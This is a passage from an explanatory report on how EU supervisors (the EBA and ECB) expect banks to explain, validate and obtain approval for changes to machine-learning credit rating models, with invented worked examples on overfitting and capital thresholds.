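In its 2023 follow-up, the EBA reported how respondents to the consultation explain their models. Shapley values accounted for 40%, better reporting and documentation for 28%, graphical tools for 20% and sensitivity analysis, which tests how the output responds to changes in the inputs, for 8%. The EBA describes these as shares of 14 respondents, but no whole number out of 14 comes to 40%. The figures would fit 25 mentions, with ten for Shapley values, seven for reporting and documentation, five for graphical tools, two for sensitivity analysis and one unaccounted for. The EBA does not explain the calculation, so this is an inference. If this is right, and the EBA counted each respondent once per tool, ten of the 14 respondents named Shapley values.

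Banks told the EBA that they generally explain both the model as a whole and individual predictions. They expected to explain models to senior managers through existing channels, with more training and documents written for each audience. AFME was less sure that this would satisfy supervisors. It asked whether a bank could use a model that it can explain in quantitative terms but not fully in business terms. It noted that partial explanations are generally acceptable in other uses of ML, and that existing techniques work well in areas such as fraud prevention.

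The German Banking Industry Committee (GBIC) objected that neither the algorithms nor the data in ML are inherently more complex than in traditional methods, and that complexity depends on the application. This is true of ML in the broad sense, since a shallow decision tree can be easier to explain than a regression with dozens of transformed variables. But the EBA's definition of ML, which it kept in 2023, covers only the more complex models. The objection is therefore a good argument for judging each model by its actual complexity, which the EBA's recommendations allow, but a weaker one against the recommendations themselves.

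### The ECB's guide

The largest euro-area banks now face more detailed expectations. On 28 July 2025 the ECB (2025) published a revised guide to internal models, adding a section on machine learning to ensure that banks can adequately explain these models and that the models' performance justifies their complexity. The ECB (2026) kept the section in the June 2026 edition. The guide explains how the ECB intends to apply the law but cannot add to it. Where the guide describes something as best practice, a bank may comply in another way.

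The ECB defines ML much as the EBA does, but more clearly excludes linear and logistic regressions. A regression with forty interaction terms would fall outside the ML section, although the ECB's general expectations on model complexity would still apply. Like the EBA, the ECB wants banks to apply the principles in proportion to the model's complexity and the role ML plays in it. It also treats ML as a reason to consider a model more complex and more material, which means more reporting to management and more validation.

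The ECB goes further than the EBA on skills. It expects enough knowledge of ML among developers, validators, internal auditors, model users, senior managers, the management body and its risk committee. In a banking group, each relevant legal entity needs sufficient knowledge of its own, so a subsidiary cannot rely entirely on its parent's expertise.

Both authorities say banks should avoid unnecessary complexity, but neither sets a threshold. The EBA weighs complexity against better prediction. The ECB also lets a bank count benefits to its organisational objectives, the efficiency of its decisions and its management of risk. That could help a bank justify an ML model that predicts only slightly better but replaces several older models. But the ECB expects more justification as the number of risk drivers grows, and wants business experts to help assess whether the drivers make economic sense.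 A model that a bank can explain only in quantitative terms, as in AFME's question, would probably not meet these expectations.

The ECB is also more specific about explanations. When a model's inputs and outputs are not related in a straightforward way, it expects banks to have tools that show how much each driver contributes across all predictions and how much the key drivers contribute to each individual prediction. The EBA recommends analysing the model as a whole, and mentions individual predictions mainly in connection with overrides. The ECB wants explanations to be robust, accurate and "actionable", meaning that the recipient can act on them, for example by overriding a rating. Different people may need different levels of detail.

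A bank must document the explanation tools it uses and their weaknesses, especially when a tool is itself a model, as LIME is. The ECB expects the bank's validators to check at least once a year whether the tools are still adequate. The EBA warned about the limits of these techniques but did not recommend a regular review.

The rest of the section covers the organisation around the model:

- Data: banks should examine input data for missing values and sources of bias. Best practice includes setting standards for whether the type, amount and source of data suit the technique.
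- Technology: systems need enough computing power, and best practice is to track model versions so that the bank can reproduce past decisions. For models that use random numbers in training, the bank should store the starting values.
- Outsourcing: a bank's policies should explicitly cover ML models when outside firms do some of the work.
- Audit: for highly complex models or models that update themselves, internal auditors should typically plan an in-depth review each year.
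- Use: internal policies should define what the model is for and where its limits are. If a bank uses the ratings in lending but leaves out part of the ML model, it should explain why.

The section also sets expectations for validation and model changes, including how banks should control automatic updates.

The ECB turns the EBA's general advice on overrides into a procedure. Staff should consult the relevant explanation tools before changing a rating, and the ECB advises banks to record which tools they used. For a model with many inputs, the record should describe the information that the model missed and why it matters for the borrower's creditworthiness. If possible, the bank should also measure whether overrides improve the ratings. The ECB regards excessive or poorly justified overrides as a strong sign that the bank should question the model's design, especially its complexity.

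## Validating the model and getting changes approved

A bank's validation staff, who work independently of those who develop a model, are responsible for testing whether the model's ratings are accurate for borrowers outside its training data. Explanation tools cannot establish this, because they show only how the model reaches a rating. The EBA suggested that validation staff may need to test complex or frequently updated models in more depth, or more often, than ordinary ones. The European Central Bank (2025) has since refined its expectations on internal validation in line with an EBA handbook on the subject.

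### How a model overfits

The EBA warned that ML models are very prone to overfitting. In its decision-tree example, a tree with two levels of questions has three splits and four predictions, while one with ten levels can have up to 1,023 splits and 1,024 predictions.

Suppose a bank trains the larger tree on its 2,000 companies, of which 20 defaulted. Each of the 1,024 end points, or leaves, holds about two companies. The 20 defaults fall into at most 20 leaves, where the tree predicts a default rate of perhaps 50% or 100%, and it predicts zero in the other thousand or so. The tree fits the past data almost perfectly, mostly because it has recorded which companies defaulted.

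The depth of the tree is a hyperparameter, a setting that fixes a model's structure or how it learns. The minimum number of companies per leaf is another. If the bank set this minimum at 200, the tree could have no more than ten leaves. The variable and the cut-off at each split are parameters.

### Testing on new borrowers and later years

A bank cannot choose the depth by measuring errors on the data that it used to fit the tree, because the deepest tree would nearly always win. If a bank sets hyperparameters from data, the EBA therefore wants it to use three separate samples:

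- The training sample determines the parameters.
- The validation sample determines the hyperparameters.
- The test sample measures the finished model's performance.

Despite its name, the validation sample is a tool for the developers and is not part of independent validation. The developers should not use the test sample until the end, because if they try fifty settings and report the one with the best test result, part of that result is luck.

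A random split of the data provides an out-of-sample test on companies that the developers did not use to build the model, but the data still cover the same years. An out-of-time test uses data from a different period, usually a later one. Article 175(4)(b) of the CRR requires both tests, and the EBA recommends comparing the results with the model's performance on the development data.

The following figures are invented. They compare how well a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model rank borrowers, as measured by AUC.

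| Data | Regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample, years 1–5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Other companies, years 1–5 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Companies in years 6–7 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The boosted trees' drop from 0.91 to 0.81 is a sign of overfitting, but it doesn't rule the model out, since 0.81 still beats the regression. The last row is more serious because it shows that the boosted trees are no better than the regression in later years. Their extra accuracy seems to have been specific to years 1–5. A validator should conclude that the bank has not shown a significant enough improvement to justify the complexity, and should recommend the regression for setting capital. Using the boosted trees could reduce the bank's capital based on a separation between borrowers that no longer exists.

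Boosted trees may still work for this portfolio. The bank may have changed its lending policy after year 5, or a single unstable risk driver may explain the loss of accuracy. If the later sample contains 10,000 companies and 100 defaults, sampling error alone could also shift each AUC by about 0.05 in either direction, though the gap between the models is less uncertain because both score the same companies. The developers can try a simpler version, but once they adjust the model to do better in years 6 and 7, those years become development data, and the bank needs newer data for a fair test.

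### How banks deal with overfitting

The EBA reported in 2023 that respondents to the consultation had confirmed that overfitting was a key challenge. Several mentioned cross-validation. In a common form, the bank divides its data into five parts, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until it has tested on every part. This makes good use of limited data, but it does not replace an out-of-time test, because the five parts usually cover the same years.

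Respondents also mentioned selecting risk drivers carefully and checking the model against economic theory. Checking against theory links validation to explanation, because a pattern with an economic reason behind it is more likely to last than one the algorithm found by searching.

One respondent pointed out that ML is harder to use for portfolios with few defaults, since training, validation and testing all need data. If the bank splits the 20 defaults among the 2,000 companies 60/20/20, it has 12 for training and four each for validation and testing. Each defaulter in the test sample then has a quarter of the weight in the AUC, so one unusual company can change which model scores higher. Cross-validation eases the problem, but the bank still has only 20 defaults to work with.

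Another respondent argued that banks cannot easily standardise how they develop and validate ML models, because the best technique depends on the case. This is a fair reason to vary the algorithm but a weaker one to vary the tests, since a bank can require an out-of-time test for any algorithm.

### Challenging the settings

Validators also have to question the model's design. The EBA wants them to pay particular attention to why developers chose particular hyperparameters, since these choices often rest on judgement. Validators can test the choices by rebuilding the model with slightly different settings. If a tree with six levels ranks companies very differently from one with five, the bank needs a good reason for choosing six.

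When software chooses the model's settings, or hyperparameters, by minimising its error, the EBA expects the bank to ensure that this does not introduce an unwanted bias. The measure of error is itself a hyperparameter, and a poor choice can produce a useless model. If 1% of companies default, a model that predicts no defaults is right 99% of the time, so a bank that minimised the share of wrong predictions might end up with a model much like that one.

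### Explaining missed forecasts

Article 185 requires a bank to compare the default rate in each grade with the estimated PD and to explain material differences. Suppose grade A has 1,000 companies and a PD of 0.5%, so the bank expects five defaults, but 12 occur. If companies defaulted independently of each other, 12 or more defaults would occur in only about one year in 200. The actual probability is higher because defaults cluster in recessions, but the validator still has to find the cause.

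The validator can look for the cause by checking grade B, where the bank expected 15 defaults. If 36 occurred, both grades did worse by the same factor, which suggests a bad year or PDs that are too low overall. If only 15 occurred, the model has probably put weak companies in grade A. With a regression, the validator can then examine a few weights to see which driver failed, but in an ML model the cause may lie in a combination of drivers. The EBA noted that it can also be hard to tell how the economic cycle affects an ML model's logic. Some respondents try to keep problems traceable by not retraining the model too often.

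### Feedback loops between models

The EBA warned about feedback loops. One could start when a payments model gives a company a poor score, which lowers its rating in the PD model. The bank then cuts the company's overdraft, and the company starts to miss payments. The payments model lowers the score again, partly because the bank cut the overdraft.

Overfitting can also pass from one model to another that uses its score. If developers train both models on the same companies, the first model's score looks more accurate in the development data than it will be in use, and the second model relies on it too heavily. A validator can look for both problems by recording which models use other models' scores, and by testing the second model without the first model's score.

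### Ratings that follow the economy

A point-in-time rating reflects a borrower's risk under current conditions, while a through-the-cycle rating aims to reflect its risk over good and bad years, so it changes less when the economy does. The EBA warned that ML algorithms may introduce point-in-time elements, which could cause rapid changes in capital requirements. For instance, recent payment data improve for almost every company in a boom, so a model that relies on them could lower its risk estimates for most borrowers at once.

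In the earlier example, the bank has spread €100 million evenly over 2,000 companies, with a risk weight of 69.61% in grade A and 105.59% in grade B. Suppose an ML model puts 1,500 companies in grade A during a boom but only 500 during a recession. If the bank leaves each grade's PD unchanged, the average risk weight rises from 78.6% to 96.6%, and the capital requirement for the same loans rises by 23%, from €6.3 million to €7.7 million. This increase comes when losses are already using up the bank's capital.

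The EBA recommended analysing the stability of ratings in light of the bank's rating philosophy, meaning how far the bank intends ratings to follow the economic cycle. It did not ask banks to eliminate changes in ratings, and a lender may have good reason to want a model that reacts quickly. The validator can run the model on data from past years, ideally including a recession, count how many borrowers change grade, and check whether the bank intended and can afford the resulting swing in capital.

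### Skills and resources

Some institutions told the EBA that validating ML models may take more time, computing power and staff. They expected to run more stability tests, put more work into challenger models and check more data sources. Most respondents said that validators need specific technical skills, such as hyperparameter tuning. A few saw no particular difficulty compared with current practice. The EBA cautioned that the responses reflected short experience or expectations about future use, so they are better evidence of banks' concerns than of the resources validation requires.

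### Updating an approved model

Supervisors approve a particular rating system, but a machine learning algorithm can retrain itself whenever new data arrive. In 2021 the EBA thought updates should generally be rare because credit risk, unlike market risk, does not change often. A break in economic conditions, the bank's processes or the data might justify an update. If updates are frequent, the weight on a risk driver can change sign between versions, and a single approval may cover many interim versions that are hard to validate. The EBA therefore recommended comparing each updated version with the last approved model, so that many insignificant changes could not add up to a material one unnoticed.

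Respondents broadly agreed but wanted more clarity. In 2023 the EBA kept the expectation of rare updates and replaced the comparison with references to an existing law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), which sorts changes to IRB models into three categories. Banks need the supervisor's permission for material changes, must notify the supervisor of some others at least two months in advance, and can report the rest afterwards, at least once a year.

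The EBA noted that, under the regulation, a change to the rating criteria is material if it significantly alters the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across grades, and that the bank defines what counts as significant. It also noted that, under Article 3(3), a bank may not split one material change into several smaller ones.

These rules apply only to the rating system that sets capital. A bank may let a challenger model retrain automatically on new data as often as the bank likes. It could run the challenger alongside the approved model for a year or two, and apply for a change only if the challenger keeps predicting better.

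### The capital thresholds

A change is also material under Article 4 if the reduction in risk-weighted assets reaches either of two thresholds. The first is 1.5% of all the credit risk-weighted assets of the EU parent's consolidated group, or of the bank itself if it has no parent or subsidiary. The second is 15% of the risk-weighted assets that the changed rating system covers. For both tests, the bank calculates the reduction on a fixed set of loans at a single date, so growth in lending cannot hide the effect of the change.

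Suppose a bank has €200 billion of credit risk-weighted assets, of which one rating system covers €10 billion. An update to that system cuts risk-weighted assets by €1.6 billion. The cut is 0.8% of the bank's total, which is below the first threshold, but 16% of the system's, which is above the second, so the bank needs permission.

If the rules didn't ban splitting, the bank could divide the update into two halves of €0.8 billion, each 0.4% of the total and 8% of the system, and neither would need permission on these tests. The bank would still have to notify the supervisor of both halves in advance, because Article 5 requires this for any change that cuts a system's risk-weighted assets by at least 5%.

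Gradual drift is harder to catch. If a bank retrains the model four times and each version cuts the system's risk-weighted assets by 4%, no single step reaches even the 5% threshold. Together, the four steps reduce the €10 billion to about €8.5 billion, a fall of just over 15%. Article 3(3) helps only if the four updates are really one change. Comparing each version with the last approved model would reveal the drift in either case. The EBA dropped this comparison from its recommendations in 2023, but a bank has good reason to keep making it.

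### The 2026 draft standards

On 30 March 2026 the EBA published a draft revision of the regulation that would class fewer model changes as material. The EBA (2026) explained in its announcement that applications had put pressure on supervisors' resources, and that the resulting delays kept banks from fixing or improving their models. Under the EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), many changes that now need permission, such as adding a risk driver, would generally need only prior notification unless they reach a capital threshold or fundamentally alter the ranking or distribution of borrowers. Removing a validation test would also need only prior notification.

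A bank moving from regression to ML would still need approval, whatever the effect on capital. The EBA distinguishes three levels of complexity: simple linear models, including simple regressions; simple non-linear models; and more complex models, such as random forests and neural networks. It regards any switch between levels as a fundamental change because the switch affects how easily people can interpret and challenge the model, or how much the model relies on human judgement.

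The EBA cites as its legal basis the second subparagraph of Article 174 of the CRR, which concerns the functional link between a model's inputs and outputs. The three levels are the EBA's own way of applying that subparagraph. They appear in a recital, while the operative text covers any change in the link that fundamentally alters the model's complexity or its reliance on human judgement.

A switch from a random forest to a neural network stays within one level, so it would need approval only on other grounds, such as a fundamental change in the ranking of borrowers. It is unclear whether a regression that gains forty interaction terms would still count as simple. Under both the present regulation and the draft, a bank that is in doubt must choose the category of highest potential materiality.

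The EBA considered relying on the capital thresholds alone, which would have cut the number of material changes by about 70%. It rejected this partly because the effects of a new way of ranking borrowers may appear only at a different stage of the economic cycle. This argument is strong for ML, because a model trained in good years may leave capital almost unchanged at first and still rank borrowers badly in a recession.

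Some respondents to the consultation on the draft wanted lighter treatment for routine retraining and argued that the rules might deter banks from developing ML, but the EBA made no exception. Putting a borrower's latest figures into the model is not a model change, but re-estimating the model on new data is, even if the method stays the same. A bank could add the latest data each year and report the change afterwards, unless other criteria apply. Re-estimation beyond this would need two months' notice, which would probably make monthly retraining impractical.

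The draft also tightens the rule on splitting changes. A bank would have to assess together all modifications of the same nature to one rating system, which should cover the two halves of 8% and arguably the four retrainings. If a change takes more than a year to introduce and phasing makes its introduction more effective and efficient, the bank could instead test each phase against the thresholds separately, after notifying the supervisor of its plan. The €1.6 billion update could therefore avoid the 15% threshold if the bank had a genuine reason to spread it over 18 months, though the supervisor could still intervene.

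The EBA sent the draft to the European Commission on the day of publication, according to the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). In early July 2026, the EU's legal database still listed the regulation's July 2015 version as current. The existing criteria apply until the Commission adopts the new ones and they enter into force, 20 days after publication in the Official Journal. The existing criteria also require a bank to get permission to replace a regression with an ML model, because a change in the modelling approach for assigning borrowers to grades is material.
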